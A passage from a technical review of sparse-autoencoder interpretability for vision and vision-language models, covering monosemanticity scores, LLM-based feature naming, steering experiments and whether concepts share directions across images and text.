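Patches ranked by contribution restored the activation faster than patches ranked by activation, so the patches where a feature fires are not always the ones that cause it to fire. The test is limited because a few patches on a blank canvas look nothing like the photographs the encoder was trained on. It also shows which patches are enough to restore an activation, but not whether each is necessary.

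*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, uses more careful language. It describes insertion as a proxy for whether the evidence is sufficient, and the "Ca" in the method's name now stands for "Concept-Anchored" instead of "Causal". It also reports a feature for the number three, whose most active patches seem to lie in arbitrary places. The contributing patches showed three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. No single patch has to contain "three", so there is no obvious place for such a feature to fire.

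To find out how common these features are, Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and counted those whose most active patches didn't match the patches that contributed most. There were few before layer 9, all of them features of the class token, which has no position in the image. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. This figure is rough because it is based on only 100 features, and the researchers acknowledge that the judgments are subjective. The count also leaves out any feature that fires on the right object but covers only half of it.

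In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) change a patch's surroundings without changing the patch. They cut two crops from one image, the second shifted one patch right and one patch down. Most patches appear in both crops with exactly the same pixels, but at a different position and with slightly different surroundings. If a feature depends only on what is in a patch, its activation should move with the content. To test this, the researchers turn each activation map into a distribution that sums to 1 and compute the average distance the activation has to travel to turn one map into the other. They divide this distance by the diagonal of the overlapping area and average the result over the five images that most activate the feature.

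In a model with 14 by 14 patches, the two crops overlap in an area of 13 by 13 patches. A feature that stays on the same dog in both crops scores 0. If its entire activation moves five patches across and five down, it scores 5/13, or about 0.38.

Most features in the three CLIP encoders had low scores, meaning they stayed with the content after a shift of one patch. But there were also separate peaks at high scores, from features that moved a long way, so identical pixels could produce quite different masks. This is strong evidence that context or position affects where some features fire, but the shift changes both at once, so it can't separate their effects.

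These unstable features may be related to a known behavior of large vision transformers, which store information about the whole image in a few patches, often in plain background areas. These patches have unusually large activation vectors and lose much of their local detail. Ro and colleagues found that the patches' locations also change between crops. In the smallest of the three encoders, the class token's attention to them shifted by 5.4 patch widths on average, compared with 2.5 for its attention to other patches. A feature for the overall scene could therefore activate on an arbitrary piece of sky, which would look like spill in a mask.

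Features can also be active everywhere except on a particular object. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2 and found some of these, which they call "Elsewhere" concepts. They also found that classification uses them. Such a feature has zero IoU with the object but still carries information about what the object is.

None of these experiments used Qwen2.5-VL. Attention could still explain some of its spill, because image patches have already passed through the whole vision encoder before they reach layer 5 of the language model. One could test this in the bench image by replacing the bench with more grass and checking whether the feature stays active on the original grass. If it doesn't, the activation there depended on the bench.

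### Splitting and absorption

An SAE can also divide one concept among several features. In feature splitting, narrower features replace a general one. A "dog" feature might split into one for heads and another for legs, each covering only part of the dog. In feature absorption, the general feature remains but stops firing where a narrower one fires instead.

Absorption can lower the training loss. Suppose the model represents "dog" as (1, 0) and "nose" as (0, 1), so a patch of the dog's back is (1, 0) and the patch with its nose is (1, 1). An SAE with separate dog and nose features reconstructs the nose patch by activating both at strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. An SAE with a dog feature and a "dog's nose" feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71) can reconstruct the same patch with the "dog's nose" feature alone at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect,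 but in the one with the lower penalty the dog feature is inactive on the nose patch, which leaves a hole in the dog mask.

Researchers have measured splitting and absorption mainly in language models. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes the standard test, which Chanin and colleagues introduced in 2024. It checks whether features detect the first letter of a word. A letter counts as split if adding more features to the best ones raises the F1 score for detecting it by more than 0.03. To measure absorption, the test counts the words on which the main features for the letter fail to detect it. *C²R* (2026) reports that a modified training loss reduced absorption in SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B and on a model with about 8 billion parameters. Absorption therefore depends at least partly on how the SAE is trained.

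For images, the link between absorption and holes in masks is still mostly inferred. Mencattini and colleagues call it fragmentation when different features explain neighbouring patches of one object, and their spatial penalty made the codes within an object more similar. This is indirect evidence that standard SAEs split visual concepts more than necessary, but it doesn't show that absorption is the cause.

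The banana feature from Qwen2.5-VL would be a good test case. If absorption caused the gaps in its mask, the missing patches should activate narrower features, such as one for banana stems, whose directions contain a large part of the banana direction. If the patches activate no such feature, a more likely cause is the TopK limit or a weak banana signal in the model itself. Liao and colleagues don't report this comparison. They do count it as progress when their own SAE has separate features for a cat and the cat's body. The body feature misses the head, so its coverage would be incomplete if one judged it as a "cat" feature.

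## How to test whether a feature means one thing

A good activation mask shows that a feature fires in the right part of an image. It doesn't show whether the feature fires for the same thing in other images, or in text. Papers on vision-language models describe features as "monosemantic", "multimodal" or "consistent", and these words cover four properties that a feature can have separately:

- **Coherent in images:** the images or patches that activate the feature show one concept.
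- **Coherent in text:** the words or captions that activate it are about one concept.
- **Active in both:** some images and some texts activate it.
- **Same meaning in both:** the concept in the images is also the concept in the texts.

One feature that Liao and colleagues found with S²AE seems coherent in both images and text but means something different in each. Its summary is "pug dog" for images and the word "umpire" for text. Another of their features stands for urban skylines in images and Pomeranian dogs in text. They present the pug feature as an example of a vision feature and the Pomeranian feature as one of a language feature, and give the other meanings only in footnotes. A researcher who checked each modality separately would count both features as successes.

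### The monosemanticity score

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) measure whether a feature is coherent in images. If it stands for one concept, the images that activate it strongly should resemble each other. To measure resemblance, they use a separate image encoder, usually DINOv2, instead of the model they are studying. The monosemanticity score of a feature takes four steps:

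1. For every pair of images n and m, compute the cosine similarity sₙₘ of their vectors in the separate encoder.
2. Rescale the feature's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the result aₙ for image n.
3. Give each pair the weight aₙaₘ, which is large only if both images activate the feature strongly.
4. Take the weighted average of the similarities over all pairs of different images:

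MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

For example, a feature might have activations of 1.0 and 0.8 on two photographs of dogs, 0.2 on a photograph of a lawn, and 0 on everything else. If the dog photographs have a similarity of 0.7 to each other, and of 0.1 and 0.2 respectively to the lawn, the score is (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.16 × 0.2) / 1.16, or 0.53. An unweighted average of the three similarities would be only 0.33, because it would count the lawn as much as the dogs even though the feature responds to it weakly.

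The formula printed in Pach and colleagues' paper divides by the number of pairs, N(N − 1), instead of by the total weight. Under that formula, a feature that is fully active on 100 identical images out of 50,000, and inactive on the rest, would score about 0.000004. They describe the score as a weighted average and report values up to 1.00, so they almost certainly divided by the total weight.

A study with 71 participants and 1,000 questions compared the score with human judgment. Each question showed the 16 images that most activated one feature next to the 16 that most activated another, and asked which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. Three people answered each question. The majority chose the feature with the higher score in 79% of cases, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Agreement was only 56% when the scores differed by less than 0.1, but above 90% when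 they differed by more than 0.5. The score therefore predicts human judgment well only when the difference between two features' scores is large.

A low score can also mean that a concept is broad. A feature for all animals would score lower than one for parrots even if both worked perfectly, because animals look less alike than parrots. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE, whose features form nested groups, on photographs of plants and animals. The smallest group has to reconstruct the input by itself, and each larger group adds more features. The average score was 0.06 for the three features in the smallest group and 0.24 for those that appear only in the largest. A feature that fires for only two nearly identical photographs gets a score close to 1, although it may miss most images that contain its concept.

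### A score for images and text together

The monosemanticity score compares images only with images, so it would be high for the feature that means "pug" in images and "umpire" in text. Kaushik and colleagues adapted it to compare inputs from two modalities. Their multimodal monosemanticity score (MMS) pairs every image that activates a feature with every caption that does. If the activations are aᵢ for the images and bⱼ for the captions, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity of image i and caption j in a separate encoder for both modalities, then

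MMS = Σ aᵢbⱼsᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢbⱼ

The images and captions don't need to belong together, because the separate encoder supplies the similarities.

In this invented example, a feature for dogs also responds to lawns. Its activations are 0.8 on a photograph of a dog, 0.2 on a photograph of a lawn, 0.6 on a caption about a dog and 0.4 on a caption about a lawn.

| Image and caption | Weight | Similarity | Product |
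|---|---|---|---|
| dog photo, dog caption | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.144 |
| dog photo, lawn caption | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.058 |
| lawn photo, dog caption | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.019 |
| lawn photo, lawn caption | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.022 |

The weights add up to 1, so the MMS is the sum of the products, 0.243. If the feature did not activate on lawns, only the dog photo and the dog caption would count, and the MMS would be 0.30.

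Even correct pairs have low similarities here, as they do in real encoders. Pach and colleagues measured an average CLIP similarity of 0.283 between images and their correct class names, and 0.185 between images and random ones. With that encoder, an MMS of 0.19 would be no better than chance. Kaushik and colleagues used another version of CLIP, so their chance level may differ. They plot the MMS of CLIP's own coordinates next to that of the SAE features.

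A feature that fires only for images has no image-caption pairs to average. Both sums in the formula are then zero, and Kaushik and colleagues set the MMS to 0. The feature can still be coherent, since captions may never mention its concept, as with the rounded edges of old photographs.

The MMS also doesn't depend on how evenly a feature responds to the two modalities. Dividing all of a feature's caption activations by 100 would leave the score unchanged, because the factor cancels. A feature that fires for 3,000 photographs and only one caption can have a high MMS if the caption fits the photographs. The modality score would show the imbalance in both cases.

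A middling MMS can have more than one cause, so it helps to also compute the score within each modality, as Kaushik and colleagues do. The table shows invented scores for four features.

| Feature | Images with images | Texts with texts | Images with texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog in both | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| pug in images, umpire in text | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| dogs and cars in both | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
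| rounded edges, images only | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The scores within each modality can't distinguish the dog feature from the pug and umpire feature. An MMS of 0.24 alone doesn't show whether a feature mixes two concepts in both modalities or has one concept in images and a loosely related one in text.

### Language models as judges

A similarity score gives no name for the concept. Liao and colleagues use language models to name it in each modality and then compare the names. Their pipeline has five stages:

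1. **Collect.** For each feature, find ten images and ten captions that activate it strongly. The captions come from Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, which described each image in one sentence.
2. **Mask.** Keep only the patches or words where the feature is active, plus a margin of one patch or word.
3. **Describe.** Qwen3-VL-8B describes the visible part of each image. A text model, Qwen3-30B, describes the highlighted words in each caption.
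4. **Summarise.** Qwen3-30B reduces the descriptions for each modality to a short phrase, or answers "no common characteristic".
5. **Compare.** Qwen3-30B scores the agreement between the two phrases from 0 to 1.

Under the instructions for the last stage, a concept and an instance of it, such as "dog" and "dog species", score 1.0. "Dog" and "dog tongue" score about 0.7, two breeds of dog about 0.5, and unrelated concepts 0. Liao and colleagues count a feature as consistent if its score is above 0, so a feature for chihuahuas in images and malamutes in text would count.

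Separate descriptions let the pipeline summarise more features than a direct method, in which a vision-language model receives all the masked images together and names what they share. At layer 5, the staged pipeline produced a summary for at least one modality for 98.8% of features, compared with 66.4% for the direct method. For a feature that stands for Big Ben, both methods summarised the text as "Big Ben". From the images, the staged pipeline produced "tall ornate clock tower with pointed spire", while the direct method found no common characteristic.

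The Big Ben summary is correct, but the 98.8% figure includes summaries whether or not they are correct. A pipeline that always answered "object" would reach 100%. Liao and colleagues don't report a check by human judges or a test on random inputs. A random-input test could give the pipeline ten masked images from ten different features and count how often it still finds a common concept.

The summarising step may produce false positives. Its instructions include an example with ten descriptions: two of human eyes, two of faces with wide eyes, one of a giraffe's leg, one of straw, and four where no description was possible. The example's correct answer is "human eye with expressive features", so four of the ten descriptions are enough for a summary. This tolerance helps when a mask is hard to read, but it also makes a mixed feature look more coherent.

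The choice of images also hides some failures. Liao and colleagues rank captions by the feature's activation alone, but they rank images by its mean activation times its best IoU with a region. Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 and an IoU of 0.2 on scattered patches of black cloth, and an activation of 3 and an IoU of 0.6 on a hat. The hat ranks higher, with a score of 1.8 against 1.0, even though the feature responds more strongly to the cloth. Leaving out messy masks makes sense for naming a feature, but a summary based on the remaining images can't show how often the feature fires in the wrong places.

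The comparison between image and text summaries needs its own control, because some summaries will agree by chance. If many features have summaries about people, the image summary of one will often match the text summary of another. Shuffling the text summaries among the features and repeating the comparison would show how much agreement to expect from unrelated features.

### Whether vision is harder than language

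Liao and colleagues also computed monosemanticity scores for features with summaries in both modalities, using SigLIP2 to measure similarity. At layer 15, the standard SAE averaged 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text. They suggest that learning features with one meaning is inherently harder for SAEs in images than in text.

This conclusion assumes that a similarity of 0.492 means the same for two images as for two texts, which may not hold because even unrelated inputs have some similarity, and the amount depends on the encoder and the kind of input. Pach and colleagues scored the original coordinates of one CLIP model with two encoders. At the last layer, the average score was 0.0135 with DINOv2 and 0.48 with a smaller CLIP model. The coordinates and their activations were the same, so the difference came from the encoder. With the smaller CLIP model, the best coordinate scored 0.50 and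 the worst 0.47, so 0.48 is close to what unrelated images would get, whereas with DINOv2 it would indicate a very coherent feature.

Similarity can differ between modalities for the same reason. If SigLIP2's text cone is narrower than its image cone, two random texts will be more similar than two random images. The captions also have a uniform style because one model wrote them all from the same prompt. And if the encoder receives only the active words, ten captions with the active word "dog" give ten identical inputs, while ten photographs of dogs all differ.

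A fair comparison therefore needs a baseline for each modality, meaning the average similarity of random pairs. A researcher can then calculate how far a feature has moved from the baseline b towards a perfect score of 1:

(MS − b) / (1 − b)

The table applies this to the reported scores with two invented sets of baselines.

| Baseline for images | Baseline for text | Images, adjusted | Text, adjusted |
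|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

If the text baseline is 0.50, text features are far more coherent than image features, but if it is 0.85, they are slightly less coherent. Vision may well be harder for SAEs, as the fragmented masks suggest, but the gap between 0.492 and 0.869 isn't evidence of this without the baselines.

The random pairs should go through the same processing as the real ones. The scores use only the active parts of each input, so the baseline for images should come from random masks of similar size, not whole photographs. Comparing two SAEs on the same modality, with the same encoder and data, avoids most of this problem because both have nearly the same baseline.

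### Retrieval, classification and naming

The scores and summaries describe which inputs activate a feature. Retrieval and zero-shot classification test whether the codes are still useful for matching images with text, and they don't require a judge or feature names.

However, accuracy also depends on sparsity, not only on whether images and text share features. When Kaushik and colleagues varied the sparsity of a standard SAE with 2,048 features, its codes reached 28.7% on ImageNet with 16 active features per input and 35.7% with 64. A comparison between SAEs is therefore fair only at the same sparsity. The codes can also classify poorly because the SAE has lost information about the image, even if its features are shared. Running the same classification on the reconstructed vectors would help distinguish lost information from a lack of shared features. If the reconstructions work well and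 the codes don't, the information is still there, but images and text represent it with different features.

Both tests also measure the dictionary as a whole, so high accuracy doesn't show that any particular feature means one thing. A feature that responds to both pugs and umpires would do little harm to accuracy if the test contained no umpires, and a rare feature affects few inputs whether it works or not.

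Researchers can test features one at a time by naming them with text. Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP vectors to detect blonde hair in photographs of celebrities. They named each SAE feature after the word or phrase whose CLIP vector was most similar to the feature's direction, then looked for the features that contributed most to the classifier. With a standard SAE, the top seven included "beautiful blonde", but also "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron".

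They attribute these names to the lack of features shared between images and text. But the features could still be coherent. An image feature for blonde hair may have a direction far from all text vectors because of the modality gap, and "cactus" may just be the closest. Looking at the photographs that activate the feature would show whether the feature itself is wrong or only its name.

### Steering

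Steering tests what a feature does to the model. Pach and colleagues tried it on LLaVA-1.5, which passes the output of a CLIP image encoder to a language model. They trained an SAE on patch vectors from layer 22 of the encoder and inserted it between the encoder and the language model. They then set one feature to a fixed value on every patch and had the language model respond to the changed image tokens, without altering the language model or the user's request.

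In one experiment, researchers gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the value of a pencil feature, the poem began to mention properties of pencils and eventually was only about pencils. They could also remove objects from LLaVA's descriptions by setting a feature to a negative value. With a knife feature, LLaVA first described the knives on a cutting board as wooden utensils and then stopped mentioning them, but it still mentioned the strawberries next to them. With a laptop feature, LLaVA first called the laptop in a photograph of a desk a computer monitor and then stopped mentioning it.

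In a larger test, Pach and colleagues set one feature at a time to 100 and asked LLaVA to name what was in the image in exactly one word. They then measured the CLIP similarity between that word and the 16 images that most activated the feature. The table shows the averages.

| Input | Features tested | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One white image | 1,000 | 0.212 | 0.259 |
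| 1,000 ImageNet photographs | 10 | 0.211 | 0.263 |

The increase is about half the difference between the scores for random and correct pairs of images and class names (0.185 and 0.283). The features' meanings in images therefore carry over to the words LLaVA produces, and not just for a few chosen examples. A comparison with random directions of the same size would strengthen the result, since a large change to every patch could affect the answer in other ways. Another limitation is that the features come from CLIP, which is also used to measure success.

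CLIP itself doesn't produce written answers, so *Steering CLIP's Vision Transformer with Sparse Autoencoders*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead measures how far the output vector for an image moves when a feature changes. This can identify features that look coherent but have little influence on the model. But a large movement isn't evidence that a feature has a single meaning, because a feature that mixes two concepts can also move the output a long way.

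Steering can work across modalities in a dual encoder too. Kaushik and colleagues used a model that maps music and text to a shared space, and an SAE they had trained to share features between the two. They encoded the request "A peaceful song", raised a feature named "violin", and searched for the closest recording. Without the edit, the search returned a recording with no violin. A small increase returned one with a violin in the background, and a larger increase returned one with the violin as the main instrument. This is a single example, but the retrieved music changed even though they edited only the text's features.

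Steering with a feature tests the effect of its direction, not which inputs activate it. Adding a "violin" direction to a text vector can bring that vector closer to violin recordings even if those recordings activate a different feature. Similarly, the pencil feature in the SAE that Pach and colleagues inserted into LLaVA can make the model write about pencils. That SAE had never received text, so the result doesn't show that the written word "pencil" would activate the feature.

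The pug and umpire feature would suit both kinds of test, because Qwen2.5-VL processes image patches and words in the same layers. A researcher could increase the feature's activation on the patches of a blank image and, separately, on the words of a neutral sentence. If the model mentioned pugs in both cases, the feature's direction would have one meaning, and the problem would be that captions about umpires activate it. If the model mentioned pugs in one case and umpires in the other, the direction would have different effects in images and text.

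## Whether a concept has the same direction in images and text

SAE features could split by modality because of how researchers train the SAE or because of the vision-language model itself. Kaushik and colleagues argue that CLIP's vectors allow a dictionary whose features respond to both images and text, but that an SAE trained only for reconstruction misses it. *Same Concept, Different Directions* argues instead that CLIP-type models represent one concept along different directions in images and text, so an SAE needs two features to reconstruct both accurately. Training an SAE to share features would recover structure the model already has if the split comes from training, but would replace two accurate features with an inaccurate one if the directions differ.

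### The argument that a shared dictionary exists

Kaushik and colleagues start from n image-caption pairs, with all vectors scaled to length 1. Their argument has four steps:

1. Each image vector has a dot product greater than some positive number c with the vector of its caption.
2. Suppose a modality-split dictionary of p features reconstructs all these vectors exactly, with at most K active features per vector and no negative activations.
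3. Then a larger dictionary exists, with p + n features, that also reconstructs them exactly. It needs at most K + 1 active features per vector, and every image shares at least one active feature with its caption.
4. The reconstruction loss doesn't reward this overlap. SAEs therefore learn split dictionaries at least partly because of how researchers train them.

Step 3 is their Theorem 1, which they prove one image-caption pair at a time. Like the bridge score, the dot product of an image and its caption is a sum over pairings of an image feature with a text feature. Because the sum is greater than c, the two features in at least one pairing must have similar directions. The proof splits that text feature's direction into a part along the image feature's direction and a perpendicular remainder, and adds the remainder to the dictionary as a new feature.

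The two giraffe features from the bridge-score example have directions (0.8, 0, 0.6) for images and (0, 0.8, 0.6) for text, with a cosine similarity of 0.36. The text direction equals 0.36 times the image direction plus 0.93 times a new direction, (−0.31, 0.86, 0.41). If a feature with this new direction replaces the text feature, a caption that activated the text feature at strength 1 can instead activate the image feature at 0.36 and the new feature at 0.93. The photograph still activates the image feature at 1, so the dot product of the two codes rises from 0 to 0.36.

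The new feature fires only for text and accounts for 87% of the caption's squared activation, so this is hardly a single giraffe feature for both modalities. The guaranteed overlap can also be tiny. If all K active features in an image and its caption have equal activations, the proof guarantees a dot product of only c/K², which is about 0.0003 for c = 0.3 and K = 32. The proof also pairs features by angle alone, so it could link an image feature for giraffes to a text feature for savannas. The theorem shows that codes can overlap, which is much weaker than showing that images and text share concepts.

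The new dictionary also grows with the training data. Kaushik and colleagues trained their main CLIP SAEs on roughly three million captioned web images, so the theorem allows for about three million new features, whereas their SAEs had 8,192. Far fewer new features might be enough in practice, because a new direction depends only on the two features it connects, so all photographs of giraffes could use the same one. But the theorem doesn't guarantee this, and a dictionary with one extra direction per training pair comes close to memorising the data.

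Step 2 also assumes a strict split, which real SAEs don't show. In a standard SAE that Kaushik and colleagues trained on CLIP vectors from COCO, 5,364 features were active for at least one image and at least one caption in a test set of 10,000 pairs. Another 2,118 were active only for images and 652 only for captions.

Step 4 doesn't account for the number of features each code uses. The split code for the giraffe caption uses one feature, while the overlapping code uses two. An SAE with a fixed number of active features could use the second one to reduce the error elsewhere, which favors the split code. The bias that Kaushik and colleagues attribute to training may then be a bias toward sparse codes when the image and text directions differ.

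### The argument that accurate reconstruction needs two features

*Same Concept, Different Directions* describes an image vector x and its caption vector y as

x = Σ zᵢφᵢ and y = Σ zᵢψᵢ

where zᵢ is the strength of concept i, φᵢ is its direction in images and ψᵢ is its direction in text. The paper's term for a difference between φᵢ and ψᵢ is cross-modal feature heterogeneity. The theory also assumes that every direction has length 1, that concepts occur independently, and that each concept is absent with a probability s close to 1. The SAE in the theory activates only one feature per input.

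Corollary 1 covers an SAE with at least 2n features for n concepts. As s approaches 1, the dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error has a separate feature for every φᵢ and every ψᵢ, because almost every input that contains a concept contains only one. To reconstruct such an input with a single active feature, the SAE needs a feature that points in exactly the right direction. If the "dog" direction in images differs even slightly from the one in text, two dog features give a lower error than one.

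Much of this result depends on the limit of one active feature. With two active features, the SAE could reconstruct the giraffe caption exactly from the image feature and the remainder, as in the proof by Kaushik and colleagues. The two results are compatible because, when the directions differ, a split gives the sparsest exact code, but other exact codes exist if the SAE can activate more features.

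### What happens when features run out

With fewer than 2n features, some directions have to share a feature. Theorem 1 in *Same Concept, Different Directions* shows that the best grouping combines directions that a single feature can represent well, with more weight on concepts that have higher squared strength when they are present. For two equally strong concepts, the shared feature points halfway between their directions, and the added error is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two directions, in units of the squared strength.

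Suppose an SAE has three features for four directions: "dog" and "wolf" in images, and "dog" and "wolf" in text. The table shows three possible mergers, with invented similarities.

| Directions merged | Cosine similarity | Added error |
|---|---|---|
| dog in images, dog in text | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| dog in text, wolf in text | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| dog in images, wolf in images | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The SAE merges the image directions for "dog" and "wolf" into one feature because that adds the least error, and both concepts remain split between images and text. A smaller dictionary would put "dog" on one feature for both modalities only if its image and text directions were closer to each other than the other pairs the SAE could merge.

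If a shortage of features sometimes removes a split, larger dictionaries should split more. Kaushik and colleagues varied dictionary size for a different reason, to check whether it affected their results. With 32 active features per input, ImageNet classification accuracy from a standard SAE's codes fell from 33.5% with 2,048 features to 32.2% with 4,096 and 29.5% with 8,192. With 16 active features, accuracy showed no steady trend. The decline at 32 fits the prediction, but it could also come from general features breaking up into narrower ones within each modality.

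Trained SAEs don't always reach the solution in Corollary 1, even when they have enough features. *Same Concept, Different Directions* reports a test on synthetic vectors with 1,024 concepts in both modalities, 512 only in images and 512 only in text, for a total of 3,072 directions. An SAE with 8,192 features, trained on both modalities, still tended to merge a concept's image and text directions when they were close but not identical. In that case, its errors were higher than those of two separate SAEs with 4,096 features each. When the two directions were identical, its errors were lower. The researchers note that dead features can leave an SAE with fewer usable features than it nominally has, which may explain the mergers.

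### Measuring the directions

*Same Concept, Different Directions* tested whether directions differ in real models by training one SAE on image vectors from COCO and another on caption vectors. Each SAE had 8,192 features, with eight active per input. For each image feature and text feature, the paper computed the correlation between their activations across matching image-caption pairs, and took a high correlation as a sign that the two features stand for the same concept. It then measured the cosine distance between the two features' directions, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. The distance is 0 for identical directions and 1 for perpendicular ones.

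The comparison covered a smaller and a larger version of CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2. Features with higher correlations tended to have closer directions, but even among those with a correlation of at least 0.8, the distances did not cluster near zero. In CLIP, an image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42, which corresponds to an angle of about 55 degrees. Two features for policemen were 0.50 apart.

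The paper suggests contrastive training as a possible cause. This training raises the dot product of matching vectors, and a concept contributes more to that dot product if it is often or strongly active. Training may therefore push common concepts to align more than rare ones. If so, distances should be larger for rarer concepts.

A high correlation is imperfect evidence of a shared meaning. An image feature for baseball might also respond to grass and uniforms, which the text feature ignores. Their directions would then differ because they represent different concepts. Rare features can also be misleading, because if an image feature and a text feature each fire only once in the dataset, on the same image-caption pair, their correlation is 1 whatever they represent. The paper acknowledges that matching features by their activations may be less accurate when images and captions correspond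 poorly.

### How much of the distance comes from the SAEs

Two SAEs can learn different directions even from identical data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of the language model Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder directions. Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

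Comparing more runs only slightly increased the share of features with a counterpart. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the others. Some of these features had a clear meaning, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. TopK SAEs, the type also used in the baseball measurement, varied more between runs than the older ReLU type.

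The two baseball directions have a cosine similarity of 0.58, so they would fail the 0.7 test. But most features in Paulo and Belrose's comparison also failed it, and that comparison did not involve a difference in modality. A control would be to train two SAEs on the same image vectors, match their features by correlation, and measure the distances in the same way. *Same Concept, Different Directions* does not report such a control, so some of its distances may come from random variation between SAEs.

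Other studies give a rough idea of how large this variation could be. The high-energy SigLIP2 features that Papadimitriou and colleagues compared across runs had an average similarity of 0.92. Dhimoïla and colleagues report an average distance of 0.31 between TopK dictionaries trained on CLIP from different starting weights, and 0.07 between ReLU dictionaries. They average over whole dictionaries rather than selecting highly correlated features, so their figures are only a loose guide.

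If random errors in the image SAE and the text SAE are independent, dividing the measured similarity by the similarity between repeated runs within one modality gives an estimate of the true similarity. The table shows this estimate for the baseball features.

| Similarity between repeated runs | Estimated similarity of the image and text directions |
|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.63 |
| 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 0.58 | 1.00 |

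Random variation could explain the whole distance between the baseball directions only if repeated runs agreed as poorly as the image and text SAEs did. That seems unlikely for a common concept, given the agreement of 0.92 for high-energy features in SigLIP2. The directions probably differ, but it is uncertain by how much.

### Captions that leave things out

*Same Concept, Different Directions* also proves that if the average cosine similarity between matching images and captions is below 1, at least one concept has different directions in the two modalities (Proposition 3). If every φᵢ equalled ψᵢ, x and y would be the same vector and their similarity would be exactly 1.

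This works only because the theory gives an image and its caption the same code z. Real captions leave out most of what is in an image. For example, a photograph of a dog on a lawn in front of a fence might have the caption "a dog". If the directions for the three concepts are perpendicular and the same in images and text, and all strengths are 1, the image vector is dog + lawn + fence and the caption vector is dog. Their cosine similarity is 1/√3, or 0.58, even though each concept has the same direction in both.

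The proposition therefore can't show that directions differ in CLIP, where missing information would lower the similarity even if the directions were the same. The assumption also excludes concepts that exist in only one modality, such as the rounded edges of old photographs. The paper's synthetic data are more realistic in this respect because they include image-only and text-only concepts.

Corollary 1 doesn't have this weakness because its loss adds the reconstruction errors for images and text without comparing an image with its own caption. Even if captions omitted half the concepts in every image, two different "dog" directions would still require two features.

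### Shared features and the modality gap

Dhimoïla and colleagues studied what different features contribute to the match between images and text. For each of six dual encoders, they trained SAEs on a million vectors from captioned web images. One version was a standard SAE that picks features one at a time, and the other had an extra training term that rewards similar codes for matching pairs. They called a feature bimodal, or shared, if images and text each accounted for at least 5% of its energy, defined as its average squared activation.

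To see which features link the modalities, they split the total bridge score into the part from combinations with at least one shared feature and the part from combinations of one-modality features alone. They report the ratio of the two parts, and the table gives this as the percentage of the total score that involves a shared feature. The last column shows how much retrieval performance dropped when they removed all one-modality features from the aligned SAE.

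| Model | Standard SAE | Aligned SAE | Drop in retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 25% | 81% | 0.125 |
| CLIP, large | 61% | 80% | 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP, small | 80% | 94% | 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 90% | 94% | 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 58% | 69% | 0.006 |
| SigLIP2 | 42% | 60% | −0.006 |

Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that shared features account for all the alignment between images and text. That fits the retrieval results for most of the models, but in the small CLIP model one-modality features still matter for retrieval. In SigLIP2, one-modality features account for 40% of the bridge score, yet removing them doesn't hurt retrieval, possibly because retrieval depends only on how candidates are ranked. If an image marker and a text marker add 0.1 to the similarity of every image with every caption, they raise the bridge score but leave the ranking unchanged.

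The one-modality features account for the modality gap. Their directions lie along the image cone or the text cone, while the shared features are roughly perpendicular to the difference between the cones. Dhimoïla and colleagues tested this by using each feature's direction to classify inputs as images or text. One-modality features should classify them well, while shared features should do no better than chance. The aligned SAE scored higher than the standard one on a combined measure of both requirements in all six models, with 0.915 against 0.847 in the small CLIP model.

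The gap between image and text vectors is more than a constant offset, so some of the information specific to images or text must vary from one input to the next. Dhimoïla and colleagues compared removing the one-modality features with an older method, which moves the average image vector and the average text vector to the same point. The older method lowered retrieval performance and left the two sets of vectors clearly apart, while removing the features did neither.

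If a shared feature has the same direction in both modalities, a change described in text should also work on an image vector. In an example from Dhimoïla and colleagues, combining a photograph of a ruby with the text "is not red but blue" should lead to a sapphire. Adding the whole text vector to the image vector gives a result unlike any real image vector, because it also adds text-only features. Adding only the shared features gave more realistic vectors in all six models, and it did not make retrieval worse on a test with photographs of clothes.

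### Whether the geometry fits either explanation

These results support the claim that shared directions exist and that an SAE trained only to reconstruct its inputs can miss them. Dhimoïla and colleagues also tested this on synthetic data for which they knew the correct dictionary. When each shared concept had almost exactly the same direction in both modalities, the average similarity between learned and correct activations was 0.29 for the standard SAE and 0.52 for the aligned SAE. When the directions differed, both SAEs scored above 0.8, so the extra training term did not create false shared features.

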